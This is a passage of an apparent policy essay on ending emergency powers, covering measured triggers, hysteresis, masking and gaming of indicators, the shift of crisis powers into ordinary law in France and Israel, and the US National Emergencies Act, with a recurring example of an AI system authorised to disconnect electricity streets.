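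## The case for measured triggers, and how to build one

A governor could meet Michigan's requirement with a vague promise about when the disaster would end. A measured trigger is more precise because it ends the emergency once a published figure has stayed below a set level for a set time. In the electricity example, the AI system's permission to disconnect streets might end after six straight weeks with 15 or fewer false commands reaching the operator's equipment.

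A measured trigger makes an emergency power depend on the need for it, which a date chosen in advance cannot do. American unemployment benefits show the harm that fixed dates can do. In recessions Congress has usually added weeks of benefit through temporary programmes that expire on a set date. Bell, Hedin and colleagues (2021), in *Why Extended UI Benefits were Turned Off Prematurely*, report that one such programme lapsed five times around the recession of 2008. Two more lapsed in December 2020. Congress renewed them within days, but about 185,000 Californians whose benefits had run out could not claim again until March 2021, even though Congress had never decided that they no longer needed help.

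A trigger also takes the decision to renew emergency powers away from whoever holds them. If the law had tied the orders for the Campbell coal plant to the region's spare generating capacity, the US energy department would have needed a capacity figure as well as its own opinion to renew them. Like an expiry date, a trigger spares an honest minister much of the blame for ending the emergency.

A published number also gives people a target. An operator that knows its threshold is 15 can work out how much protective equipment to buy, and its customers can follow the count.

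Menon (2026), in *Clarity Before Crisis*, makes a related argument about when emergency financial powers should start. The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, may lend in "unusual and exigent circumstances", which the law leaves undefined. Menon thinks that if Congress listed the facts that must hold before the Fed can lend this way, officials would act with more confidence and courts could check them more easily. He concedes that regulators would then be unable to act in a crisis the list did not cover. An end condition has the same weakness, because the power may lapse while a danger the condition doesn't measure continues.

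### The parts of a trigger

| Part | What the law has to settle | Electricity operator |
|---|---|---|
| Indicator | What to count | False commands that reach the equipment |
| Threshold | What level is low enough | 15 a week |
| Duration | How long the figure must stay there | Six weeks in a row |
| Data source | Who collects the figures, and how | Automatic logs, which the operator must send to the energy regulator |
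| Certifier | Who confirms that the condition holds, and by when | The regulator, within three days |
| Consequence | What happens then | The permission lapses and engineers approve every disconnection |

The last two parts determine whether the trigger binds anyone, though most of the argument tends to be about the threshold. A US border measure shows how a certifier can weaken a trigger. In June 2024 President Biden's proclamation *Securing the Border* (Federal Register, 2024) suspended entry for most people who crossed the southern border without permission. The suspension would end 14 days after the Secretary of Homeland Security made "a factual determination" that encounters had averaged fewer than 1,500 a day for a week. (An encounter here is roughly one instance of officers catching someone who has crossed between official entry points.) The proclamation set no deadline for this, so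 a reluctant secretary could have kept the suspension going by not making the determination. Either a deadline or a rule that the published figure automatically ends the power would close that gap.

Triggers also differ in what happens when the figure crosses the threshold. The power may lapse automatically, or an official may only have to decide again and publish reasons. This weaker version is safer if the indicator proves misleading, but it restores the discretion that the trigger was meant to remove.

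### Why the starting level should be higher

If the law set a single threshold of 20 incidents a week, the AI system's permission would be in force after any week above 20 and suspended after any other. If incidents averaged 20, chance alone would switch the permission on or off in about half of all weeks, and engineers would not know from one week to the next whether they were in charge.

The usual remedy is hysteresis, which means switching on at one level and off at a lower one. A thermostat similarly starts the heating a little below the target temperature and stops it a little above, so the boiler doesn't switch on and off every minute. If the permission started at 26 or more incidents in a week and stopped at 15 or fewer, the same average of 20 would produce a change only about once in eight weeks, even without a rule about duration. If the two levels were reversed, an emergency could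 meet its end condition on the day it began.

The border proclamation used hysteresis, with the suspension ending below 1,500 encounters a day but restarting only at 2,500. The later asylum regulation, published in the Federal Register as *Securing the Border* (2024), shows why switching the measures on and off is burdensome. When they began, the Border Patrol needed six days to increase the number of people it put into fast-track removal under the new rules from about 60 a day to about 1,500. Asylum officers and immigration judges needed training, and every restart would have taken more staff time.

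The gap between the two levels has a drawback. The lower the ending threshold, the longer people live under the emergency, and the more likely it is that the figure never falls that far.

### Two triggers with a record

Extended Benefits, a US programme, has switched on and off with unemployment since it was created in 1970. It gives up to 13 or 20 more weeks of payments to people who have used up their ordinary unemployment benefit, which lasts up to 26 weeks in most states. It pays people instead of restricting them, so ending it too early does more harm than ending it too late. But its trigger has all the parts an emergency law would need.

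The programme uses two rates. The insured unemployment rate is the share of workers covered by unemployment insurance who are claiming ordinary benefits, averaged over 13 weeks. The total unemployment rate, averaged over three months, comes from a household survey and includes jobless people who are not claiming benefits. The Congressional Research Service's *Unemployment Insurance* (2026) gives the formulas.

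| Applies in | Condition | Extra weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Every state | Insured rate of at least 5%, and at least 120% of its average for the same weeks of the previous two years | 13 |
| States that choose it | Insured rate of at least 6% | 13 |
| States that choose it | Total rate of at least 6.5%, and at least 110% of its level in the same period of either previous year | 13 |
| The same states | Total rate of at least 8%, with the same 110% test | 20 |

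A Labor Department rule in the Federal Register (2016) explains that the benefits end when a state no longer meets any of the conditions in its law. Payments then stop at once, even for people partway through their extra weeks. The starting and ending levels are the same. The programme instead limits switching by averaging its figures and by requiring about 13 weeks without payments before a state can start again, even if the state suffers mass layoffs just after its benefits end.

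Anyone can follow the process. The Department of Labor's *Trigger Notice No. 2020-47* (2020) lists each state's unemployment rates beside the date on which its benefits began or will end. In early December 2020 it listed Arizona with an insured unemployment rate of 4.78 percent, almost six times the average for the same weeks of the two previous years, and an end date of 12 December.

The programme responds to recessions and switches off. It started in every state except South Dakota during 2020, according to Bell and colleagues. No state has had benefits payable since April 2022, and the Department of Labor (2026) reports that none met the conditions in mid-August 2026.

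But it can also end without a recovery. The formula compares unemployment with earlier years, and in a long recession that baseline rises. After two bad years, a state may fail the test simply because unemployment is no worse than before. Congress dealt with this after 2008 by letting states look back three years instead of two, an option that the Congressional Research Service (2013) records as running until the end of 2013.

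The Federal Reserve's experiment with a threshold was looser. It had cut its main interest rate almost to zero in the financial crisis of 2008, and had been telling markets roughly how long this would last by giving dates. In December 2012 it replaced the dates with numbers. According to the statement from the Federal Reserve (2012), the rate would stay near zero at least as long as three conditions held:

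- unemployment was above 6.5 percent;
- forecast inflation one to two years ahead was no higher than 2.5 percent;
- longer-term expectations of inflation were stable.

The statement added that the bank would "also consider other information", including other measures of the job market.

Unemployment then fell faster than the bank had expected, partly because some people had stopped looking for work, which lowers the rate without anyone finding a job. In March 2014, with unemployment at 6.7 percent, the bank replaced the number with a broad assessment of the economy. It did not raise interest rates until December 2015, when unemployment was about 5 percent.

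This was consistent with the original promise, which had only ruled out an increase while the conditions held. The promise was useful guidance to investors, and the "other information" clause let the bank allow for a misleading indicator. In an emergency law, the same clause would defeat the purpose of the trigger, because officials could, without breaking the rule, keep a power for another year and a half after the figure crossed the threshold.

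### A threshold below the new baseline

Suppose the attacks on the electricity operator die down to a steady rate, averaging λ incidents a week. If incidents occur independently, the weekly counts follow a Poisson distribution, and the chance of exactly k incidents in a week is e^(−λ)λ^k/k!. Adding up the chances for every k from 0 to 15 gives p, the probability that a week qualifies.

The permission ends after n qualifying weeks in a row. The expected wait, in weeks, is

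(1 − p^n) / ((1 − p)p^n)

which equals 1/p + 1/p² + … + 1/p^n. The later terms are the large ones when p is small, because a single bad week resets the count to zero, even if it comes after five good ones. The table compares the six-week rule with a rule that asks for only one good week.

| Lasting average | Chance that a week qualifies | Expected wait for one week | Expected wait for six in a row |
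|---|---|---|---|
| 12 incidents | 0.844 | 1.2 weeks | About 11 weeks |
| 15 incidents | 0.568 | 1.8 weeks | About 67 weeks |
| 18 incidents | 0.287 | 3.5 weeks | About 2,500 weeks, or 48 years |

An average of 18 is 50% higher than an average of 12, but the wait is more than 200 times as long. The threshold of 15 looks reasonable in either case, and even at an average of 18, more than a quarter of weeks would meet it. A threshold set below the new baseline makes an emergency practically permanent, even though the law contains an end condition and nobody votes to extend it.

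Real attacks tend to come in waves, so quiet weeks would cluster, and the actual wait at an average of 18 would probably be shorter than 48 years. But the emergency would then end in a lull between two waves, which the six-week rule was supposed to prevent.

If the average is 18, raising the threshold to 22 would cut the expected wait to about 11 weeks. But nobody knows the new average when writing the law, and disease thresholds have the same problem when a virus becomes endemic. Legislators can at least ask for a table like this one before they vote. They can also add an expiry date, so that if the permission is still in force after a year, parliament has to decide whether the danger remains high or the threshold was wrong.

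US border officials did check whether their threshold was achievable. They found that from 2013 to 2019, before the surge, the weekly average had stayed below 1,500 a day for 28 consecutive days 71 percent of the time. But monthly figures in the Congressional Research Service's *The Biden Administration's Revised Proclamation and Final Rule, "Securing the Border"* (2024) show an average above 2,500 a day in every month from February 2021 to June 2024. In 2024 nobody could be sure which period was the better guide to the future.

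### Masking

Masking occurs when a measure keeps its own indicator low, so that the indicator cannot show whether the measure is still needed. Extended Benefits provides an unusually clear example. Since 1980, the insured unemployment rate has counted only people on ordinary benefits. People who move to an extension programme drop out of the count while still unemployed, so the rate can fall because people have been out of work longer.

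Minnesota's extra benefits started in May 2020 and ended that December, when the insured unemployment rate fell to 4.80 percent, below the 5 percent threshold. Bell and colleagues recalculated the rate to include people on extensions and found it was 7.41 percent and rising. More than 25,000 people received the extra benefits in the final week, though many of them soon qualified for a programme that Congress renewed. The researchers count 33 states and territories where the benefits ended this way from autumn 2020, and more than 300,000 people who had been receiving them.

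The remedy here is fairly simple, since the government already knows who is on an extension and could count them. The main cost would be paying benefits for longer.

Masking is harder to deal with when a measure prevents the harm instead of relabelling it. If the AI system disconnects streets fast enough to stop an attack from spreading, damage to the network will be low. That may mean the attackers have gone, or that only the system is holding them back. Counting something the measure doesn't affect would help. False commands that reach the equipment are a better indicator than homes without power, since the attackers send them whether or not the AI system is allowed to respond. Border officials reasoned the same way when they compared the sharp fall in crossings with a much smaller fall in encounters inside Mexico, and concluded that many people were still heading north. But these figures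 measure the harm less directly, so they are a poorer guide to how much damage would follow if the measure stopped.

A more direct test is to switch the measure off in one place. The operator could hand every disconnection decision in a single district back to its engineers for a month and compare the damage with that in similar districts. This gives much better evidence than any count taken while the measure is running everywhere. But it exposes people in that district to whatever the measure was preventing, and attackers who hear about the trial can wait until it is over.

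### Gaming the indicator

Once an important decision depends on a number, people have a reason to change the number without changing what it measures. This is known as Goodhart's law, after the British economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in the 1970s that statistical relationships tend to break down when governments use them for control. An operator that wants its AI system to keep the permission could start recording trivial faults as incidents. A minister who wants to announce a success could narrow the definition. Attackers could keep the emergency going indefinitely with sixteen easy intrusions every sixth week.

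The people who make the rules may also affect the count without meaning to. In early 2026 about 1.85 million Americans were on state unemployment benefits, almost the same as a year before, although more people had lost work. *UI Benefits Have Not Kept Up With the Rise in Unemployment*, from the workers' rights group NELP, cites state rules on benefits as a major reason. States normally pay half the cost of Extended Benefits, so they have some motive to keep claims low, but that doesn't show that any state has done so to avoid the trigger.

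Officials can also change the trigger. Seven weeks after the border suspension began, the White House's *President Biden's Presidential Proclamation and Joint DHS-DOJ Interim Final Rule Cut Encounters* reported that the weekly average had dropped below 1,800 a day, close to the ending threshold of 1,500. In September 2024, the Federal Register's *Amending Proclamation 10773* (2024) made that threshold harder to reach. The weekly average now had to stay below 1,500 for 28 days in a row, and the count would include unaccompanied children from countries other than Mexico and Canada, whom the original proclamation had left out. Between 5 June and 31 August, encounters were below 1,725 on 40 days under the old count, but on only 15 under the new one.

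The government had respectable reasons for both changes. A storm or a holiday could briefly lower the figure, and children take up more staff time than adults. One member of the public also told the government that some migrants were gathering near the border to wait for the restrictions to end, a sign that people were responding to the trigger. Even so, the officials who held the power changed the condition for ending it as the figure approached the threshold, and both changes made the ending less likely.

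One safeguard is to fix the definition for the length of the emergency unless the legislature votes to change it, and to have a body that gains nothing from the result do the counting. A second indicator also helps, such as customer reports that can be compared with the operator's logs. Independent figures matter even more when an AI system produces the data used to judge it. Fixing the definition does make honest mistakes harder to correct. If leaving out the children really was an error, the administration would have needed a vote in Congress to correct it, and the Senate had already failed to pass a border bill twice that year.

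### When the figures stop

A trigger depends on somebody continuing to collect the data, often for years after the crisis has left the news. Budgets shrink, staff move to other work, and people get tired of filling in forms. Data collection can also stop suddenly. During the US government shutdown of October and November 2025, the household survey that produces the unemployment rate did not take place. According to The Washington Times (2025), this was the first time the Labor Department had failed to publish a monthly rate. The California EDD's *Federal Shutdown's Aftermath Further Delays California Labor Market Data Reporting* confirmed that state rates for October, which the optional triggers for Extended Benefits use, were also missing.

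The survey was less reliable when it resumed. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *2025 federal government shutdown impact on the Current Population Survey* gives a response rate of 64.0 percent for November, the lowest on record, against an average of 68.4 percent over the previous year. A change in the unemployment rate had to reach 0.26 percentage points to be statistically significant, up from 0.21 in September. Quartz's *A big blank in the October jobs report* reports that the bureau had also lost a quarter of its staff since the start of the year. The gap in the data did little harm to the Extended Benefits programme because no state was receiving those benefits at the time, but it could have done a great deal of harm in a deep recession.

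The law should specify what happens when a figure needed for the trigger is missing. Coercive powers should lapse after a short grace period, so that whoever holds them has a reason to keep the survey going and doesn't gain from letting the data collection fail. The drawback is that a budget dispute or a broken server could end a power in the middle of an attack. Benefits should probably continue, because otherwise unemployed people would lose support when the government failed to count them. In both cases, the law should fund the data collection for as long as the measures last, even when hardly anyone reads the statistics.

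### Who chooses the number

Critics can object that a trigger presents a political choice as a technical one. An engineer can estimate how much damage 15 or 22 incidents a week would cause, but not how much damage people should tolerate before they take a power away from a machine.

The history of Extended Benefits supports this objection. During the pandemic, when the federal government temporarily paid the whole cost, 13 states adopted the more responsive triggers based on the total unemployment rate, but wrote laws that ended them when the federal money ended. A U.S. Senate bill, the *UI Modernization and Recession Readiness Act of 2025*, proposed starting benefits at a total unemployment rate of 5.5 percent instead of 6.5. Economic research can inform that choice, but much of it depends on how generous the programme should be and who should pay. Even the seemingly technical decision in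 1980 to count only ordinary claimants determined who got help forty years later.

Menon proposes that Congress set triggers itself and hire its own experts to advise it. He argues that leaving the details to agencies no longer means leaving them to specialists, because political appointees increasingly decide what agencies do. But judgement is hard to remove, even from one of his model statutes. The Stafford Act, which governs federal disaster aid, lists hurricanes, earthquakes and other catastrophes, but somebody still has to decide whether the damage is "of sufficient severity and magnitude".

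The objection is right that setting a threshold means deciding how much harm is tolerable, but it applies at least as strongly to the alternatives. A minister who keeps an emergency going has made the same decision, usually without stating a figure. With a trigger, opponents can argue about the number before anyone knows which side it will favour. The best protection is to have statisticians define and count the incidents and elected members choose the threshold in a recorded vote.

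Where the threshold is written down also matters. The border trigger existed only in a proclamation and a regulation. On 20 January 2025 President Trump issued a new proclamation that suspended entry and access to asylum until the president found that an "invasion" had ceased. According to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *An Overview of Trump 2.0 Policies* (2026), the earlier restrictions would probably have stopped applying within weeks or months under their own terms, because so few people were crossing. In September 2025 the Secretary of Homeland Security extended a separate finding of a "mass influx" after a "review of the current situation at the border", according to the Federal Register's *Finding of Mass Influx of Aliens* (2025).

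According to the House Homeland Security Committee's *Border Brief* (2026), the Border Patrol was making 323 apprehensions a day on the southwest border by May 2026. That was about a fifth of the old ending threshold. A federal appeals court ruled against the asylum restrictions in April, but they were still partly in force at the start of May. Congress could have made the trigger much harder to discard by writing it into the statute that lets presidents suspend entry.

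## The case for moving long crises into ordinary law

Under the border trigger, officials knew when a special measure should stop. A legislature can avoid having to decide this by passing the measures it still wants as ordinary statutes, subject to the usual debate, budgeting and court oversight, and letting the declaration end.

Governments get emergency powers because a parliament cannot write a good law in an afternoon. After two years it has had enough time, so ordinary law can replace those powers even if the danger remains. The O'Neill Institute, a health-law centre at Georgetown University, made this argument about Covid once vaccines had arrived. It cited the WHO's definition of an emergency, in which governments suspend normal procedures to avert a disaster, and pointed out that disease modellers were by then predicting further clusters of cases. Officials who can see an outbreak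 coming can plan narrower measures for it, as they do for seasonal flu, without declaring an emergency.

Foreseeability is an unreliable test, though, because Florida expects hurricanes every year and still needs emergency powers when a bad one arrives. The argument is stronger if statutes cover the part of a crisis that officials can plan for and emergency powers are kept for surprises. Israel came close to this during Covid. According to the legal review for the Knesset's *Discussion of the Government's Request to Declare a State of Emergency Again* (2022), Israel's parliament gradually replaced some of the government's emergency regulations with statutes. When the Omicron variant appeared in November 2021, the government made one new emergency regulation, which let the security service help trace infections and lasted four days.

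How long an emergency lasts also depends on what the government says the emergency is. In spring 2020 the Canadian province of Alberta decided to let its Covid emergency expire. It had declared the emergency to stop hospitals from overflowing, and about 45 patients were using the thousand beds set aside for them. Neighbouring British Columbia seemed to be in better shape, but extended its emergency with, in the premier's words, "no likely end in sight". The Canadian Civil Liberties Association sided with Alberta, arguing that if the existence of the virus is the emergency, nothing about the emergency will be short-lived.

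Ordinary law also lets judges review crisis powers more strictly. Once a state withdraws its derogation from a human-rights treaty, each power must comply with the treaty in full, and judges no longer have to decide whether an emergency exists, a question on which they usually defer to the government.

### Emptying a declaration before ending it

Suppose the electricity operator's emergency brought in four rules. The AI system may disconnect streets without approval. The operator may buy equipment without competing bids, and must send other networks details of every attack within an hour. Newspapers may not publish the location of substations.

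Parliament would begin by listing these powers, with the legal source and latest use of each. It can drop the power over purchasing once the operator has installed its new equipment, and the ban on newspapers if nobody can show that it ever hindered an attacker. Sharing details of attacks is useful in any year, so it becomes an ordinary duty. The permission to disconnect streets is much harder to settle. Parliament could refuse to continue it, or re-enact it with safeguards that exempt hospitals, limit disconnections to 2,000 homes at once, require an engineer's review within ten minutes, and provide compensation for mistakes. The declaration ends once Parliament has dealt with every power on the list.

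Moving crisis powers into ordinary law takes more work than a renewal vote, which is one reason legislatures put it off. A renewal keeps every power that depends on the declaration, useful or not, without anyone having to defend each one separately. The World Health Organization can take a similar but milder step by replacing an alert with longer-lasting standing recommendations.

### France's controlled exit

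France extended its 2015 state of emergency six times before it ended. In July 2017 President Emmanuel Macron promised to lift it that autumn. A report to the Assemblée nationale, the lower house, set out a plan to extend the emergency one last time, to 1 November, and then pass a law moving some of the emergency tools into ordinary law with stronger safeguards. The law committee's report, *Renforçant la sécurité intérieure et la lutte contre le terrorisme* (Gauvain, 2017), called this a "controlled exit".

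Parliament passed the law, known by its French initials as SILT, in time for it to take effect as the emergency lapsed. Its first four articles drew on emergency tools, as the think tank Terra Nova's *État d'urgence, terrorisme et sécurité intérieure* (2018) observed. (A prefect, in the table, is the state's representative in a French department.)

| Power | Under the emergency | Under the 2017 law |
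|---|---|---|
| Searching homes | A prefect could order a search without a judge's approval | A judge in Paris must approve it first |
| Controlling a suspect's movements | Up to 12 hours a day confined at home, and up to three visits a day to the police | Confined to an area no smaller than the home municipality, with at most one visit a day, for up to 12 months in total |
| Closing places of worship | Until the emergency ended | Up to six months, to prevent terrorism, with time to go to court first |
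| Security zones | Police could search bags and cars in named places for 24 hours at a time | Bag and car searches, with consent, around a site at risk of terrorism, for up to a month at a time |

Parliament did not keep other emergency powers, including curfews and general bans on public meetings. The safeguards it added were uneven. Searches now required a judge's approval, which was a large change, and suspects had much more freedom because they could go to work instead of being confined at home for half the day. But a security zone could now last a month instead of a day.

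These four powers, left over from an earlier emergency, had been introduced on a trial basis and were due to lapse on 31 December 2020. Covid then filled the parliamentary timetable. According to a later report to the Assemblée nationale, the powers were useful and effective, but the epidemic had made a thorough debate difficult. The Assembly therefore voted to extend them only to 31 July 2021, which delayed their review.

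In 2021 the government asked parliament to make the powers permanent and add to them. In its bill, presented to the Assemblée nationale, it cited three years of experience and a terrorist threat that was still very high throughout the country. Parliament passed the law, and Article 1 repeals the expiry clause (Journal officiel, *LOI no 2021-998 du 30 juillet 2021*, 2021). The law also extended the closure power to premises attached to a place of worship. The government had also proposed keeping some people who had served sentences for terrorism under movement controls for up to two years, but the Constitutional Council, which reviews French laws, struck that part down.

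The trial did make the government come back and argue its case. But a high level of threat had also been the reason for the emergency, and it is weak evidence of whether the powers worked. A better trial would have set out in 2017 what the government had to show by 2020, such as how many searches had led to a prosecution.

### Honey, lifts and detention in Israel

Israel's provisional legislature declared an emergency in 1948 without defining it or giving it an end date. Yearly renewals began only after the law changed in 1996. The emergency lets the government make regulations that override statutes, usually for three months. Between 2005 and 2019 the government did this only twice, both times to keep essential work going at the Atomic Energy Commission.

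The renewals had more to do with the laws that depended on the emergency. Ministries had used one of them, a 1957 law on controlling goods and services, to regulate whole industries. The Knesset legal team counted 9 laws and 165 orders that depended on the emergency in 2009. They covered diamonds, honey, lifts and taxi meters, and at one time pitta bread and the sale of camel meat. American sanctions similarly depend on declared emergencies.

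In 1999 the Association for Civil Rights in Israel asked the Supreme Court to end the state of emergency. The state replied that it could not, because the laws that depended on it would lapse. The court monitored the effort to replace those laws for more than a decade and complained in 2008 that it was going too slowly. In 2009 a Knesset committee began summoning ministries to explain their delays, and in May 2012 the court rejected the petition, partly because of the committee's efforts.

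The number of laws and orders that depended on the state of emergency fell from 174 in 2009 to 30 in 2016, but then only to 19 by June 2022. Progress slowed partly because of elections. A bill on honey production passed its first vote in the parliament that sat until 2019 and had to start again in May 2022. Some of the remaining 19 were also much harder to replace, above all the law on administrative detention, which allows the state to hold people without trial. The Knesset cannot renew the emergency for that law alone, so renewing it also keeps the order on honey in force.

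The Israel Democracy Institute's *Extending the Declaration of a State of Emergency* (2021) proposed binding deadlines for replacing the remaining laws that depend on the emergency, after which the Knesset would stop renewing the declaration. The legal team's review suggests that this is less risky than it sounds for a country that often goes to war. Some of these laws, including the one on detention, would only go dormant when the emergency ended, and would return to force as soon as the Knesset declared a new one. Only the laws that would lapse permanently would have to be replaced before the deadline, among them a power to stop people from leaving the country on security grounds and rules for East Jerusalem companies founded under Jordanian law.

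No such deadline was in place when war began in October 2023. In December 2024 the Knesset renewed the state of emergency by 29 votes to 7, with 82 of its 120 members absent, according to JNS's *Israel's state of emergency extended for a year*. The war has also brought new emergency rules on holding terrorism suspects, which the Knesset extended in July 2026 until January 2027, according to NEWSru.co.il's *Emergency rules on the detention of terrorists extended to January 2027* (2026).

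Israel also uses a separate declaration for immediate danger, the "special home front situation", which gives the army extra powers over civilians when an attack is likely. The Israel Democracy Institute's *Operation Rising Lion* (2025) explains how it differs from the ongoing state of emergency. A country whose emergency never ends needs another way to signal unusual events, but this second declaration is becoming routine too. *'High likelihood of attack'* (Eichner, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the defence minister sought to extend it past that month's election, although no restrictions were in force. A Knesset committee later extended it to 1 December, according to Walla's *Committee approves extending the special home front situation to 1 December*.

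### Whether this makes the exception permanent

The Italian philosopher Giorgio Agamben argued in *State of Exception* (2003) that the exception was becoming the "dominant paradigm of government in contemporary politics". In his account, emergency rule can outlive any declaration because governments absorb its methods into their everyday work. On that view, a law like SILT removes the last sign of an emergency without ending it.

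French lawyers made the same complaint. Beaussonie wrote that exceptional law had "ended up becoming" the ordinary law. The public-law professor Xavier Latour reports in *La loi renforçant la sécurité intérieure et la lutte contre le terrorisme* that this worried critics more than anything else in the 2017 text.

More recently, in April 2024, Israel's Knesset let the government shut down foreign broadcasters that it considered a threat to security. The power was at first tied to the wartime emergency, but in December 2025 the Knesset extended it to the end of 2027. Arab News' *Israel extends foreign media ban law until end of 2027* (2025) describes the new version as a replacement for temporary emergency legislation. A power can therefore last longer when it is no longer tied to an emergency.

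The legal scholar Alan Greene sees danger both in permanent emergencies and in handling crises through ordinary law. His *Permanent States of Emergency and the Rule of Law* (2018) rejects the idea that modern threats are permanent by nature. How threatening something is depends partly on the judgement of whoever decides, so Greene wants courts to treat whether an emergency is temporary as a legal question. But in *From the War on Terror to Climate Change* (2022), an essay for Verfassungsblog, he also defends formal declarations because they have a "quarantining effect", which lets a court accept a harsh measure as part of an emergency without changing what the constitution allows at other times. Many states passed their Covid rules without declaring an emergency, and Greene fears that those rules could become precedents for responding to a threat that is much harder to verify.

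In *Law in Times of Crisis* (2006), Oren Gross and Fionnuala Ní Aoláin give reasons to doubt that the quarantine works. They question the assumption that a clear line separates normal times from emergencies, and a declaration protects very little if that line has already disappeared. Emergencies overlap, temporary measures stay in force, and officials and the public get used to them. Britain's Prevention of Terrorism (Temporary Provisions) Act 1974 was supposed to last six months, but versions of it lasted until the permanent Terrorism Act 2000 replaced them.

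Gross and Ní Aoláin explore a model in which officials who have to break the law in a catastrophe do so openly, then ask the public to approve or condemn what they did. They do not conclude that ordinary law should absorb emergency powers. The model keeps those powers out of the statutes and might suit a brief catastrophe, but it is hard to see how anyone could run an electricity network that way for years.

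Defenders of ordinary law reply that it is better to debate a permanent power openly than to renew it out of habit. French legislators had to decide who must approve a search, while most members of the Knesset did not attend the vote on an emergency that still covered detention without trial. This reply has some merit, but ordinary lawmaking can be hasty too. Binder and colleagues note that nobody asked the Constitutional Council to review France's Covid emergency statute before it took effect, and that the Council considered challenges only months later. Under ordinary law, public pressure also remains weak against powers that, unlike lockdowns, a government can confine to what Greene calls a "suspect community".

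France alone cannot settle the argument, because its search and movement powers became both narrower and permanent. Following each power for a decade after it moves into ordinary law would help. If Agamben is right, officials will find new uses for it, courts will seldom limit it, and parliaments will almost never repeal it. If the defenders are right, officials should use it less than they did in the emergency, and legislatures should sometimes narrow or repeal it. Either result would need to be compared with countries that kept renewing their emergencies, since officials may also use a power less because the threat has faded.

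Britain's record on detention does not fully fit either prediction. The Terrorism Act 2000, which allowed Britain to end its Northern Ireland derogation, let police hold a terrorism suspect for up to seven days before charge. Parliament raised the limit to 14 days in 2003 and to 28 in 2006, after refusing the government's request for 90. The limit returned to 14 days in January 2011, so the power did not only grow. But it fell because the 28-day limit needed renewing every year and the government let it expire.

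## Do expiry dates end emergencies? The US record since 1976

The United States has tried yearly renewal, which ended Britain's 28-day detention limit, on a much larger scale. Under the National Emergencies Act (NEA), every national emergency lapses after a year unless the president renews it. About fifty emergencies are in force now, fifty years after the Act passed.

### Four emergencies nobody had ended

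In 1973 a Senate committee led by Frank Church, a Democrat, and Charles Mathias, a Republican, reviewed the emergency powers available to American presidents. It found about 470 provisions in federal law, and four declared emergencies that nobody had ended. Franklin Roosevelt had declared the first in March 1933, when the banks were failing, and Harry Truman the second in December 1950, over the Korean War. Richard Nixon had declared the third in March 1970, over a postal strike that lasted about a week, and the fourth in August 1971, when he put a surcharge on imports for about four months to correct the balance of payments.

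The old declarations still mattered because a president could use them for new purposes. The embargo on Cuba, for example, rested on the emergency Truman had declared over Korea.

Congress responded with the NEA, which Gerald Ford signed in September 1976. The Act ended the powers from the four old emergencies after two years and set rules for new ones. It exempted the law behind the Cuba embargo, and presidents can continue that embargo under a separate arrangement by signing a determination each year.

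The Preamble's *Forty-Eight Emergencies and Counting* points out that the National Emergencies Act gives the president no powers. Those remain in other laws, which cover matters as minor as the disposal of garbage at sea. The Act doesn't define an emergency either, so Congress relied almost entirely on the procedure for ending one.

### How the Act works

A president who declares an emergency must name the statutes he intends to use, and may add others by later order. According to the law's text on govinfo, the US government's publications site, the emergency ends on its anniversary unless the president publishes a notice in the preceding 90 days that it will continue and sends the notice to Congress. The notice doesn't have to contain evidence, and nobody has to approve it.

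The 1976 Act required each house of Congress to meet every six months to consider a vote on ending an emergency. It also let Congress end the emergency at any time by a concurrent resolution, which both houses pass and the president does not sign.

Congress ignored the six-monthly review for four decades. Opponents of the trade embargo on Nicaragua argued in *Beacon Products v. Reagan* (1987) that the emergency behind it had lapsed because Congress hadn't reviewed it. A federal appeals court disagreed, holding that the review gave members a chance to force a vote and that an emergency continued if they didn't take it. An emergency does end, however, if the president doesn't renew it.

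The Supreme Court removed the other check in *INS v. Chadha* (1983). An immigration judge had let Jagdish Chadha stay in the United States after his student visa expired, and the House of Representatives overruled the judge by a simple vote, as the immigration statute allowed. The Court held that Congress can change people's legal rights only by passing a measure through both houses and presenting it to the president. That also invalidated the NEA's concurrent resolution, which did not go to the president. In 1985 Congress replaced it with a joint resolution, which a president can veto.

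Before this change, a majority in each house could end an emergency. Now a president who wants to keep one can veto the resolution, and overriding the veto takes two-thirds of each house, or 290 votes in a full House. By contrast, under the last stage of Ackerman's scheme of rising majorities, 88 members of the House could end an emergency by refusing to renew it.

In 2019, President Trump declared an emergency at the southern border to pay for a wall that Congress had refused to fund. The House voted to end the emergency by 245 to 182 and the Senate by 59 to 41. Trump vetoed the resolution, and the House fell 38 votes short of overriding him. Congress passed a second resolution that autumn, which Trump also vetoed.

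Even a vote is not guaranteed. The Act's fast-track rules should prevent party leaders from blocking a resolution, since a committee has 15 calendar days to report it and a floor vote follows soon afterwards. But the Act also recognises "the constitutional right of either House to change the rules" at any time. In March 2025 the House changed them to protect new emergencies that the president was using to impose tariffs. It resolved that the remaining days of the session would not count as calendar days for resolutions against those emergencies, so the 15 days never ran out. The House did not vote to end the emergency over Canada until February 2026, when the resolution passed narrowly.

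### Ninety-one entries

The best record of how the Act has worked is the Brennan Center's *Declared National Emergencies Under the National Emergencies Act*, a running list kept by a law and policy institute at New York University. It has 91 entries, from November 1979 to January 2026, with renewals recorded up to 22 June 2026. Sorted by outcome, they look like this:

| Outcome | Entries |
|---|---|
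| Still in force | 51 |
| Ended by a president's order | 32 |
| Lapsed because no president renewed them | 5 |
| Ended by Congress | 1 |
| Unclear | 2 |

The unclear entries are orders on data and cybersecurity that seem to have amended earlier emergencies instead of declaring new ones. Seven of the 51 emergencies in force have no renewal listed. Three were less than a year old in June 2026 and did not need one yet. The other four date from January and February 2025. The American Immigration Lawyers Association's bulletin *President Trump Issues Continuation of Multiple National Emergencies* (2026) records that one notice in January 2026 continued all four, along with the border emergency.

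One more national emergency has begun since June, declared in the White House's *Declaring a National Emergency to Secure the United States Bulk-Power System* (2026). That makes 52 in effect, assuming the president has renewed every emergency that has reached its anniversary since June.

The oldest emergency, over Iran, is 47 years old. Thirteen have lasted more than twenty years, and the median age is about eight years. Presidents have been declaring emergencies more often. An analysis of the Brennan Center's data, published in The Spokesman-Review, found an average of about seven declarations per four-year term between January 1981 and January 2025. There have been 12 since then, in less than two years.

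### Five lapses

The expiry date is supposed to end an emergency that no longer has a purpose, without anyone having to announce its end. For example, President Obama declared an emergency over H1N1 influenza in October 2009. There is no sign that anyone ended or renewed it, so it lapsed a year later.

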